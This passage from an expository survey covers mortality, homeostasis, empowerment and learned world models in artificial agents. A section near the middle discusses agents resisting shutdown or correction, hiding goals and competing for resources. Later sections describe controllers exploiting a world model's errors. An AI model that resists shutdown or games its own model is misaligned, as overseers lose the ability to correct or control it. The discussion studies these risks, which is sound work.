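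Defenders of virtual bodies can point out that the virtual rodent's body is more than a connector, since changing its mass changes what the network learns during training. But the body doesn't depend on the network, because its skeleton stays intact whatever the network does. Joints that wear out, one of the additions that Christov-Moore and colleagues list, would create that dependence.

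## Simulated death and virtual needs, 2014 to 2026

A simulated body whose joints wore out would have something to lose, but in most simulators the worst that can happen to an agent is that its episode ends. The program marks certain states as terminal, such as a walking robot having fallen over. When the agent reaches one, the program stops counting its rewards and starts another episode with the same network, as it did for the starving animal.

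### Why an agent avoids death or seeks it

The value of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from then on. No rewards follow a terminal state, so its value is zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on what the agent would get by staying alive. Suppose it receives +1 for every step it survives, and the discount factor is 0.99. Living on for ever is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

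so death costs the agent 100. Now suppose the designer charges it 1 for every step, perhaps to make it finish a task quickly. Living on is worth −100, and death is a great improvement. The task itself may not be enough to change this. If the goal is worth 10 and lies 20 steps away, the steps cost about 18.2 and the goal, after discounting, adds about 8.2. The total is about −10, so the agent does better to walk off the nearest ledge.

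Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They proved that if rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, and if rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's choices, because it shifts the value of every option equally. When the agent can die, the same addition can change its choices, because the value of death stays at zero.

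An engineer can therefore make an agent that avoids death seek it instead by subtracting 2 from every reward, without changing its body or its world. This supports Di Paolo's complaint that a robot succeeds or fails only by the experimenter's standard. Nobody could adjust a bacterium's need for sugar in this way, because the bacterium would fall apart without sugar even if it had evolved to swim away from it.

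The reset is useful, however, because an agent that really ended at death could not learn from dying. Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, another idealised agent, which starts by giving some credence to every environment a computer could simulate. They show that in the long run it becomes certain that it will survive on its present course, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. For example, suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death at each step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the risky world is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, so if the agent survives them, its credence in the risky world falls from 50 per cent to about 11. Only dying could show conclusively that the world is risky, and the agent can't observe its own death.

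The network controlling Yoshida and colleagues' simulated starving animal avoided this problem because it trained on the record of each fatal episode and then received another body. But this means that only the body died, while the network that learned from the death continued.

### A meal that costs something when the eater is full

Reinforcement learning takes rewards as given, so it does not explain why food should be rewarding at all. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that a reward is a reduction in need. Each internal variable $h_i$, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point $h_i^*$, and the animal's drive is its overall distance from these set points:

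$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

An outcome that changes the internal state from $H$ to $H+K$ produces a reward of $D(H) - D(H+K)$. The parameters $m$ and $n$ set the shape of the drive. When both equal 1 and there is only one variable, the drive is the distance from the set point. The table gives the reward for a meal that adds 0.3 to an energy level whose set point is 1.0.

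| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Reward with $m = n = 1$ | Reward with $m = 2$, $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.09 |

In both versions, as with the starving animal's food, a meal has a negative reward when the animal is full. The second version also makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal, which is why Keramati and Gutkin require $n > m > 1$. It also makes one need reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal in the middle row is also thirsty, with its water 0.8 below the set point, the reward for the same meal is only about 0.09.

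Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set points, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the difference between the first drive and the last. An animal with energy at 0.8 could eat at once and get a reward of 0.2. It could also let its energy fall to 0.1, losing 0.7, and then eat until it reached 1.0, gaining 0.9, for the same total of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the second plan's total falls to 0.11, so the animal avoids coming close to starvation.

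The theory also explains how animals can respond to a need before it arises. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm up at the cue, because doing so reduced its later deviation from normal temperature.

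Homeostatic reward gives an agent a reason to avoid hunger, but a weaker reason to stay alive than one might expect. An agent exactly at its set point can't reduce its drive any further. Any later gain only makes up for an earlier loss, and discounting makes that gain count for less, so the agent's future is worth at most zero, the same as death. The simulated animal is also penalized for tilting and using force, which pushes the value of its future below zero. If its arena had a trapdoor that ended the episode at once, and the program counted death as zero, as is usual, a perfectly fed animal would do best to step through it. The animal stays alive because it can die only by starving or overeating, and both involve large losses first. An engineer could add a penalty for dying, but would have to choose its size.

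Most later work of this kind concerns what homeostatic agents can do. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a 2023 agent, built by Yoshida and two others, that switches between behaviours according to its internal state. It outperformed a standard agent and one that switched according to everything it observed, and its advantage grew in more complex environments.

### Keeping one's options open

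Some researchers have tried to derive self-preservation without choosing any set points. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 that an agent should seek states in which its actions could make the most difference to what it senses next. They called this quantity empowerment:

$$E(s_t) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the next sensor reading $S_{t+1}$ reveals about the action $A_t$. Empowerment is the maximum of $I$ over all probability distributions of the action, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. If nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can distinguish. An agent that can step in four directions on an open grid and sense its position has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three results and its empowerment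 is about 1.58 bits. A dead agent gets the same result whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero.

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids death without any reward for survival. On a narrow bridge in a high wind, it would keep away from the edge, since being blown off would leave it with no choices. The designer still decides what the agent can sense and do and how far ahead it looks. A short horizon can lead to different actions from a long one.

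Christov-Moore and colleagues report similar behaviour in the agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, which seek the greatest variety of future actions and states. These agents go straight to food when their energy is low and wander freely otherwise.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, tested empowerment maximisation against Froese and Ziemke's two requirements. They make a good case that it provides adaptivity, because empowerment falls as an agent approaches a state it can't leave. They also argue that it supports constitutive autonomy, because an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to do so. They liken this circle to the way a living system maintains its own organisation.

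Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment can maintain a precarious existence but can't bring one about. They also assume that something has already established the boundary between the agent and the world. Froese and Ziemke found these parts of the problem hardest, so the argument leaves most of it unsolved. A robot that tries to preserve its ability to act remains the same robot if it fails. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that switching off an ordinary robot does it little immediate harm, because it doesn't need to keep repairing itself.

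### Robots designed to be vulnerable

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that a machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They proposed making robots vulnerable, using soft materials that can tear and sense their own damage instead of the usual protective armour. They thought that such machines might develop something equivalent to feeling.

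In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a software version. Like Froese and Ziemke, they objected that nothing Di Paolo's light-seeking robots did could impair the robots' own operation. Their network recognises handwritten digits, which also affect how it learns. Digits 5 to 9 can raise its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, and digits 0 to 4 can lower it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred digits, the network may accept or reject the current digit, and with it the change in rate. To decide, the program runs two copies of the network through the most recent digits, one with the changed rate and one without, and keeps the rate of the more accurate copy.

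The experimenters then made the task unstable by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels, so that, for example, every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate. With a swap about every hundred digits, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. It had raised its learning rate, which helped it overwrite outdated labels. When the labels became stable again, it was slow to lower the rate.

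This is a real benefit in an unstable world, although Man and colleagues did not compare their method with the standard optimisers that also adapt the size of each change. It is less clear that the network was vulnerable. They write that if the network misreads a digit, it could mispredict the digit's effect, but in their published pseudocode the effect follows the label that the network predicts, so a 3 that it mistakes for an 8 acts on it as an 8 would. The program also tries out each change before adopting it. And a bad learning rate makes the network learn badly but does not end its existence.

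The philosopher Matthew Sims (2022) requires much more in *Self-Concern Across Scales*. (He is not the Karl Sims who evolved virtual creatures.) He imagines an agent that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten, and suggests that it lacks something basic to intelligence. He calls the missing property self-concern, a system's tendency to return to states in which it can keep maintaining itself. Self-concern need not involve self-awareness.

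Sims argues that self-concern in organisms has three necessary features:

1. The organism takes in energy and material and controls their use in building and repairing itself.
2. Its outer surface provides information about both the world and its own condition, as skin does when friction begins to damage it.
3. Its parts and the whole share a common fate. If the cells in a person's body began competing with one another for resources, each might still look after itself, but the person would not survive.

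The first feature explains why self-concern is difficult to achieve in software. A system that doesn't wear out has no need to produce itself, so the energy it collects can't have the value that food has for an animal. Sims is therefore cautious about homeostatic reinforcement learning, which he thinks will bring robots closer to having standards of their own only if the robots can go beyond the values their designers gave them. He is more hopeful about robots that carry microbes in fuel cells, like EcoBot-II. Such a robot would have to keep its microbes fed to keep moving, and he suggests that the microbes' self-concern could give rise to self-concern in the whole robot.

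### Terminal states without a reset

Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and their colleagues try to state such conditions in terms that also apply to simulated agents. They call an agent *sensitive* to a state of its world if that state changes how its sensors, its policy, or the actuators that turn the policy's choices into actions work. Ordinary simulated agents already meet this condition through training, which is why Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that they have a formal level of embodiment.

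The concession makes embodiment a matter of how much of the agent the world can affect. The world can affect slightly more of Man and colleagues' classifier than of an ordinary agent, because what the classifier reads can alter how it learns. A living organism is at the far end of the scale, since the world can alter or destroy any part of it. The scale is useful for engineers, but it doesn't identify the point at which an agent begins to have something at stake.

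They use mortality for that, and call an agent mortal if its world contains states from which it can't continue or be reset. An agent has *integrity* as long as it can avoid such states, so a robot that drives off a cliff loses its integrity before it hits the ground. Its *health* is the likelihood that it will keep its integrity over some period. Its *vulnerability* is the extent to which changes in its sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely. Death is the extreme case of irreversibility, which they measure by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Restoring a shattered glass jar, for example, takes much more of both than putting its lid back on.

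Removing the reset makes less difference to the agent's calculations than this suggests. The program gives a terminal state the value zero whether or not another episode follows, so two agents with the same network and history will act identically until they die, even if only one of them will get another body. Christov-Moore and colleagues also say that terminality is relative to the agent, since outsiders might restore some of its parts. But an ordinary agent can't reset itself either, so their distinction depends on what other people do after the agent's death.

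This shows only that the two agents differ in what ends at death, not in how they behave. That difference can still matter. A person who unknowingly had a perfect backup would behave just like someone without one, yet the death of the person without a backup would be the greater loss.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an implemented agent that applies this distinction. The agent learns to use language with partners while its body declines, and it is not reset after it dies. Its body is a single quantity that can only decrease, so the agent can't repair it. The evidence comes from one configuration in one scripted setting, and the study leaves open whether such an agent makes sense of anything.

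### Deleting the weights for good

The strongest reply on behalf of simulated agents is to make death final. When one of the starving animal's nutrients left its range, the computer would erase the network and every copy of it. The animal could hardly learn to forage under this rule, because its training depended on starting again after each death. It would have to begin with a copy of a network trained under the old rule, and the computer would have to erase the original network too.

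Such an animal would meet the demand for stakes, as the drone in a gale does, because its survival would depend on how it acted. If virtual objects are real digital objects, as Chalmers holds, something real would cease to exist when it died.

Erasing a network when it starves would not meet the enactive demand that a system maintain itself. Eating would only prevent another program from erasing the network. If that program crashed, the network could starve for years and remain intact, whereas a bacterium breaks down on its own when its metabolism stops. An outside threat can put a life at stake, as it does for a hostage, but hostages have something to lose before anyone threatens them, and whether the network does is the question at issue.

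A better design would make decay the default. Most computers' working memory stores data as small electric charges, which leak away unless circuits keep refreshing them. If the refreshing depended on simulated food, a starving network would fade without any command to erase it. The circuits would still maintain the network, though, and the network would only obtain the food that kept them running. One could go further and make the network rewrite its own weights as they faded, using processes that depended on those weights. It would then have much of what enactivists mean by autonomy, since its processes would sustain one another and would stop if it did not renew them. An enactivist who still denied that it had anything at stake would have to explain what living matter adds, as in the dispute over the simulated cell.

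Others would put the mortality in the hardware. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" in 2022. Ordinary software is immortal in his sense because the same weights can run on any suitable machine and survive the loss of any one machine. Hinton considered hardware whose components vary in unmeasured ways from one copy to the next. A network could learn to use the peculiarities of its own chip, but its weights would be useless on another. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his conclusion that "the computation they perform is mortal: it dies with the hardware".

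Kleiner notes that a mortal computation might be an ordinary one whose details no programmer knows, or it might depend on physical properties that no ordinary program has. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation at all, it is a mortal one. If pain were a program, every creature in pain would have to be able to carry out the program's basic operations, and some conscious animals presumably can't. One might object that the same computation can be built from different basic operations. Kleiner also grants that an immortal computation might still be able to realise a mortal one.

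Mortal computation makes copying difficult, which deals with the worry about backups, but it doesn't make the hardware maintain itself. If its connections held their settings without power, a chip with unrepeatable quirks could sit in a drawer without losing what it had learned. Its accidental destruction would be no different in kind from that of a statue.

Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds the missing requirement by defining its project in enactive terms, as the study of systems that assemble and maintain themselves. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ororbia presents this approach as a route to machines with a personal cause for what they do. *Mortal Computation* also argues that computing within memory would save energy, because moving data between separate memory and a processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on it. That saving doesn't depend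 on self-maintenance, since a chip that can't repair itself could also compute within its memory.

Some critics think no such addition is enough. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop's argument against "tin-can robotics", their term for the expectation that a robot with enough sensors, behaviours and capacity to adapt would come to understand something. Nasuto and Bishop say this confuses complex behaviour with significance for the robot itself. The argument works against a robot that merely has more cameras, but it is weaker against a network that fades unless it feeds itself, because that design adds a dependence without making the behaviour more complex.

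### Agents that resist the off switch

If any of these designs succeeded, people might find it harder to switch the agent off. Guckelsberger and Salge say that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to prevent its own shutdown, because a robot that is off can do nothing. Sims adds that a self-concerned agent might hide its immediate goals, as some animals do when they feign death, and might compete with people for resources.

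Christov-Moore and colleagues give the same warning about their own proposal, that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more open to correction because it shares people's priorities. They also expect agents that have learned what can't be undone to be cautious about drastic actions. But permanent shutdown can't be undone either, so the same caution would give an agent a reason to resist it.

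Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that care for others will develop from shared vulnerability, since an agent whose future depends on others gains by keeping them well. Their most direct evidence is a 2024 study by Yoshida and Man in which two agents both had to maintain their internal levels to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the experimenters included the partner's deviation from its required levels in the agent's own drive, so that feeding a hungry partner reduced that drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this as extending the boundary of the self. But the result counts against their hope, because both agents were vulnerable in every version and care appeared only when the experimenters built it into the reward.

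Martin and colleagues suggest giving an agent only negative rewards, so that it would try to end its own operation and would succeed once it became capable enough, before it could become a threat. They call the idea tentative because an agent trying to destroy itself may do a lot of damage in the process.

Sims also asks whether people would be obliged not to obstruct an agent that had an intrinsic concern for its own existence, even if it were not conscious. Resistance to shutdown would not prove such a concern, because an agent given a reward of +1 for every step will also resist, and subtracting 2 from each reward would make it seek shutdown.

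## Agents that learn a world model and train inside it, 2018 to 2026

Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animal had to starve many times before it learned to eat. An agent that could predict starvation should need fewer deaths to learn. Sutton's Dyna could practise on its own record of a maze, but it stored that record in a table, which is no use to an agent with a camera because the agent almost never receives exactly the same image twice.

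David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the table with neural networks that could make predictions from unfamiliar images. (The 2026 survey of the same name is a separate work.)

### Practising Doom in a dream

Their agent has three parts. The compressor turns each video frame into a list of 32 or 64 numbers and is trained to rebuild the frame from that list. The predictor, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, takes the current list and the agent's action and gives a probability distribution for the next list. The controller chooses the action by multiplying the current list and the predictor's memory by a set of weights.

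For a car-racing game, the controller had only 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in the compressor and about 422,000 in the predictor. The two larger networks learned only to compress and predict, using data from 10,000 runs in which the car drove at random. Only the controller learned from the reward, and it was small enough to train with an evolutionary algorithm.

The racing controller trained in the game itself and never used the predictor to try out moves in advance. When its only input was the compressed frames, it averaged 632 points and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding the predictor's memory raised the average to 906, and 900 counts as solving the game. The memory presumably helped because predicting the next frame requires keeping track of things a single frame doesn't show, such as speed.

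For the shooting game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside a learned model of the game, which they called a dream. The agent stands in a room where monsters on the far side throw fireballs at it, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. This time the predictor also learned to predict whether the agent would die at the next step, so it could fully replace the game during the controller's training. In the real game, the controller then survived for 1,092 steps on average, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard, even though the dream didn't keep the number of monsters right.

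### Cheats that work only in the dream

In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller made it vanish by moving in a particular way, which is impossible in Doom itself. The predictor had learned from random play, and the controller moved into situations that random play rarely reaches, where the predictions were wrong in its favour.

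An agent trained inside a learned model can get high scores by exploiting the model's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the usual name for the problem, model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had an extra advantage because it could read the predictor's whole memory, as if a human player could see the game engine's internal variables as well as the screen.

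They addressed this by making the dream less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program draws the next list of numbers from the predictor's distribution. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
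| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller did not learn to dodge and did worse in the real game than random play. A higher temperature made it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors reliably, but too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from. Jakobi and colleagues found the same trade-off in 1995 when they varied the noise in a hand-written simulator.

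The two controllers that did best in the dream did worst in the game, so dream scores alone are misleading. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in real Doom. They also expected random play to provide inadequate data for harder tasks, where an agent can reach much of the world only after learning some skill. For those tasks, they recommended a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, uses what it finds to improve its model, practises in the model, then repeats.

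### How Dreamer predicts and corrects itself

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs this loop continuously. It also trains the compressor and the predictor together (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), so the compressor learns to keep information that helps with prediction. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

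DreamerV3 summarises its situation at step $t$ in two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ carries forward what the agent has seen and done. The second part, $z_t$, stands for whatever the past leaves uncertain. If the agent is turning a corner in a cave, $h_t$ might record the cave and the turn, and $z_t$ whether there is lava round the corner. The network computes them as follows:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

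Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $x_t$ is the new observation. The distribution $p$ is the prior, a guess about the lava before the agent has looked, and $q$ is the posterior, which also uses the new image. The agent uses the posterior while it acts in its environment, so every observation corrects its summary. When it imagines, it has no new images, so it draws from the prior and uses the result to predict the next step. Other parts of the network use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

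Training minimises the sum of three losses. The prediction loss is large when the network reconstructs the image badly or wrongly predicts the reward or the end of the episode. The dynamics loss measures, in nats, how far the prior is from the posterior. Training adjusts the prior to reduce this gap, so the network learns to predict what the next image will show. For a single yes-or-no variable, if the posterior gives lava a 90 per cent chance and the prior gave it 50, the gap is about 0.37 nats. If the prior had given it 80 per cent, the gap would be about 0.04.

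The representation loss measures the same gap but adjusts the posterior, with a tenth of the weight, so that the network's summaries become easier to predict. The network could then make prediction trivial by recording almost nothing. To prevent that, Hafner and colleagues ignore the gap whenever it falls below 1 nat, and training then concentrates on the prediction loss.

### Short dreams and a critic

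Dreamer's policy, the actor, learns entirely from imagined sequences. Each begins from a state based on a real past observation and runs for 15 steps. Short sequences limit how far errors can build up. If every predicted step had a 99 per cent chance of being right, and one mistake spoiled everything after it, the chance that a whole sequence was right would be

$$0.99^{15} \approx 0.86, \qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

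This is a simplification, because errors vary in size and not every error matters. Ha and Schmidhuber's dreams could last 2,100 steps, and they can't have matched any real game for that long, but they only had to produce fireballs that behaved roughly as real ones do. Still, a long sequence gives the model more chances to drift into a situation that couldn't occur, and the policy more chances to exploit it.

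In Minecraft, a game of exploring and building in which the agent acts 20 times a second, 15 steps last three-quarters of a second. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer bridges the difference with a second network, the critic, which estimates the discounted reward to come from any state. The target for both networks is

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big]$$

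where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 0 if the model predicts that the episode ends and 1 otherwise, and $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the next state. At the last step the critic's estimate stands in for everything after it. With $\lambda = 0$ the target would rely on the critic after a single imagined step, and with $\lambda = 1$ only at the end of the sequence. Dreamer uses 0.95.

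If a reward lies 100 steps away, at first only sequences that begin within about 15 steps of it contain the reward, so the critic learns to value those states. The critic then learns to value earlier states from sequences that end in the states it already values, and after about seven such rounds the value reaches the agent's starting point. The actor makes actions more likely when they led to a higher return than the critic predicted.

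Neither network's training changes the world model. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) explain in *DayDreamer* that if it did, the predictions would become too optimistic. The agent could then raise its expected reward by changing its forecasts, and would have little need to act well.

### One configuration, 150 tasks and a few diamonds

Researchers usually have to adjust a reinforcement-learning algorithm for each new kind of task. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. It outperformed PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, overall in every group, and beat many algorithms that specialists had tuned for a single group. In the maze group it outscored specialised agents that had ten times as much experience.

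DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where an agent has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, and dig deep underground for a diamond. DreamerV3 learned from scratch, without human examples, and received a reward for each of 12 milestones. Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents, and all ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. No agent of any other type did. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. The researchers had simplified the controls so that the agent could craft an item with a single command and break blocks more easily.

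### Learning to walk without a simulator

The Minecraft and Doom agents had no contact with the physical world. Wu and colleagues ran Dreamer on four real robots without a simulator or demonstrations. One, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, started on its back. It learned to roll over within five minutes and to stand about 20 minutes later, and after an hour it was walking. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

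Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal needed about 34 days of simulated walking, while Dreamer needed one hour of real walking because it did most of its practice inside its learned world model. The comparison is loose, since ANYmal also learned to climb stairs. Wu and colleagues report only one training run for Dreamer's walking robot, and they had to carry it back whenever it reached the edge of the room. They also wrote the reward, with separate terms for staying upright, the angles of the hips, shoulders and knees, and speed.

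Two of the other robots were arms that learned from camera images to move objects between bins, which took eight to ten hours. Dreamer's imagined sequences contained errors here too, such as an orange ball that turned green.

### Training from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without playing the game itself during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. A network with two billion parameters first learned to predict the video from the actions. It then learned to predict what the players did and what rewards they got, which gave it a policy that imitated them. Finally, the policy practised inside the frozen model, starting from moments in the recordings.

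A world model that can't learn from its mistakes is especially open to exploitation by the policy trained inside it, and Dreamer 4 has several protections. The training penalises the policy for straying far from what the human players did, which tends to keep it in situations the model has seen. The model generates each frame by refining random noise in four passes. Hafner and colleagues found that fewer small errors built up when the network predicted the finished frame directly instead of the change from noise to frame. Dreamer 4 also corrupts earlier frames slightly before predicting the next one, so that the model depends less on details it may have got wrong.

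Dreamer 4 then played the real game for 1,000 episodes of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent that imitated the same recordings, but started from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Throughout each episode, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of prompts that specified which item to get next, so it didn't have to work out that a diamond requires iron.

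People could also play inside the model, where they completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed only 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures the player had never built. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change into others. Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game".

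### Longer plans and changing policies in 2026

Much of the work of 2026 tackles the same two problems: errors that accumulate, and policies that take the agent into situations its model has not learned. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the model in two. One part proposes situations the agent could reach soon, and the other finds the actions that would get it there. This lets the planner use a few large steps instead of many small ones. On long tasks, the method performed 135 per cent better than planning with a single model.

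Another difficulty is that the policy changes during training. A robot that learns to grasp from the side instead of from above will encounter views of its hand that were rare in its model's training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that trains the model on the updated policy's new attempts. The survey also covers Horizon Imagination, which reduces the computation needed for long imagined sequences by generating several future frames at once.

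Dreamer's actor trains on imagined futures but, in use, picks each action without looking ahead. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains a single network to propose actions and generate images of their results, so that it can compare and revise plans before acting. Training it to compare imagined futures further improved its performance in four environments, including in settings that differed from its training data. *DreamTest* (2026) uses an adapted version of Dreamer's world model to look for starting conditions in which a trained agent would fail, without running each one in the real environment.

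### Models against reflexes

Brooks argued that a robot does better by sensing the world directly than by relying on a model of it. Comparing agents that learn a world model with model-free agents is a modern test of that view.

| Task | Dreamer | Model-free agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, average score after 100 million steps | 9.1 | 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 |
| Road Runner, an Atari game | 150,402 | 423,995 (PPO) |
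| Real four-legged robot, one hour | Walks | Rolls over but can't stand (SAC) |
| Real arm moving balls between bins, eight hours | 2.5 balls a minute | Pick a ball up and drop it in the same bin (Rainbow, PPO) |
| Small wheeled robot driving to a goal, two hours | Reaches it and stays close | About as good (DrQv2) |

Dreamer's advantage is greatest where experience is hard to collect and rewards are rare. The model-free arms probably failed because they needed more attempts than anyone could run on a real machine. On the wheeled robot, which received a reward at every step for being close to its goal, the model gave no clear benefit. The systems compared differ in more than whether they have a model, so these results can't show exactly how much the model contributes.

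The case for a learned model is weaker when experience is easy to collect, as it was for Rudin and colleagues, who used thousands of simulated robots. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in traditional simulators. That would not vindicate Brooks, because a hand-written simulator is also a model of the world, although it is outside the agent and used only during training.

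### The proof that general agents contain a model

A model-free agent may still contain a world model that nobody built into it. Zhu notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues begin from Brooks's thesis and prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model.

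Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability $P$, this agent must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)P$, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

The proof shows how an outsider can recover the model by watching which goals the agent picks. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time, but the outsider doesn't know this. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals for 20 presses of the button, either that the door opens at most 13 times or that it opens more than 13 times. A competent agent picks the second, which has a 61 per cent chance. When the outsider raises the dividing line to 14, the agent picks "at most 14", which has a 58 per cent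 chance. The outsider sees the choice flip at 14 and estimates the probability as 14/20, or 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model.

For a true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error bound is about 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals and 0.07 if it can handle 101. With a failure rate of 90 per cent, the agent must handle 901 sub-goals for the bound to reach 0.07. An agent that can handle long plans must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

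The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the error bound for the agent with 101 sub-goals is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent could know little about that event. The guarantee also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover a model from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind.

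They also tried the method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and unchanging rules, where the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out death, since an agent that starves can't get back to a state in which it is alive. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the world of Yoshida and colleagues' animal, or of any organism. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent sees the full state.

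Someone who sides with Brooks could also question the word "contain". The proof shows that the agent's choices determine the model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A policy could pass the test without any component that stores a probability or predicts a next state. Brooks objected chiefly to a separate, explicit description that a planner uses, and the theorem doesn't rule out an agent without one, provided its responses carry the same information.

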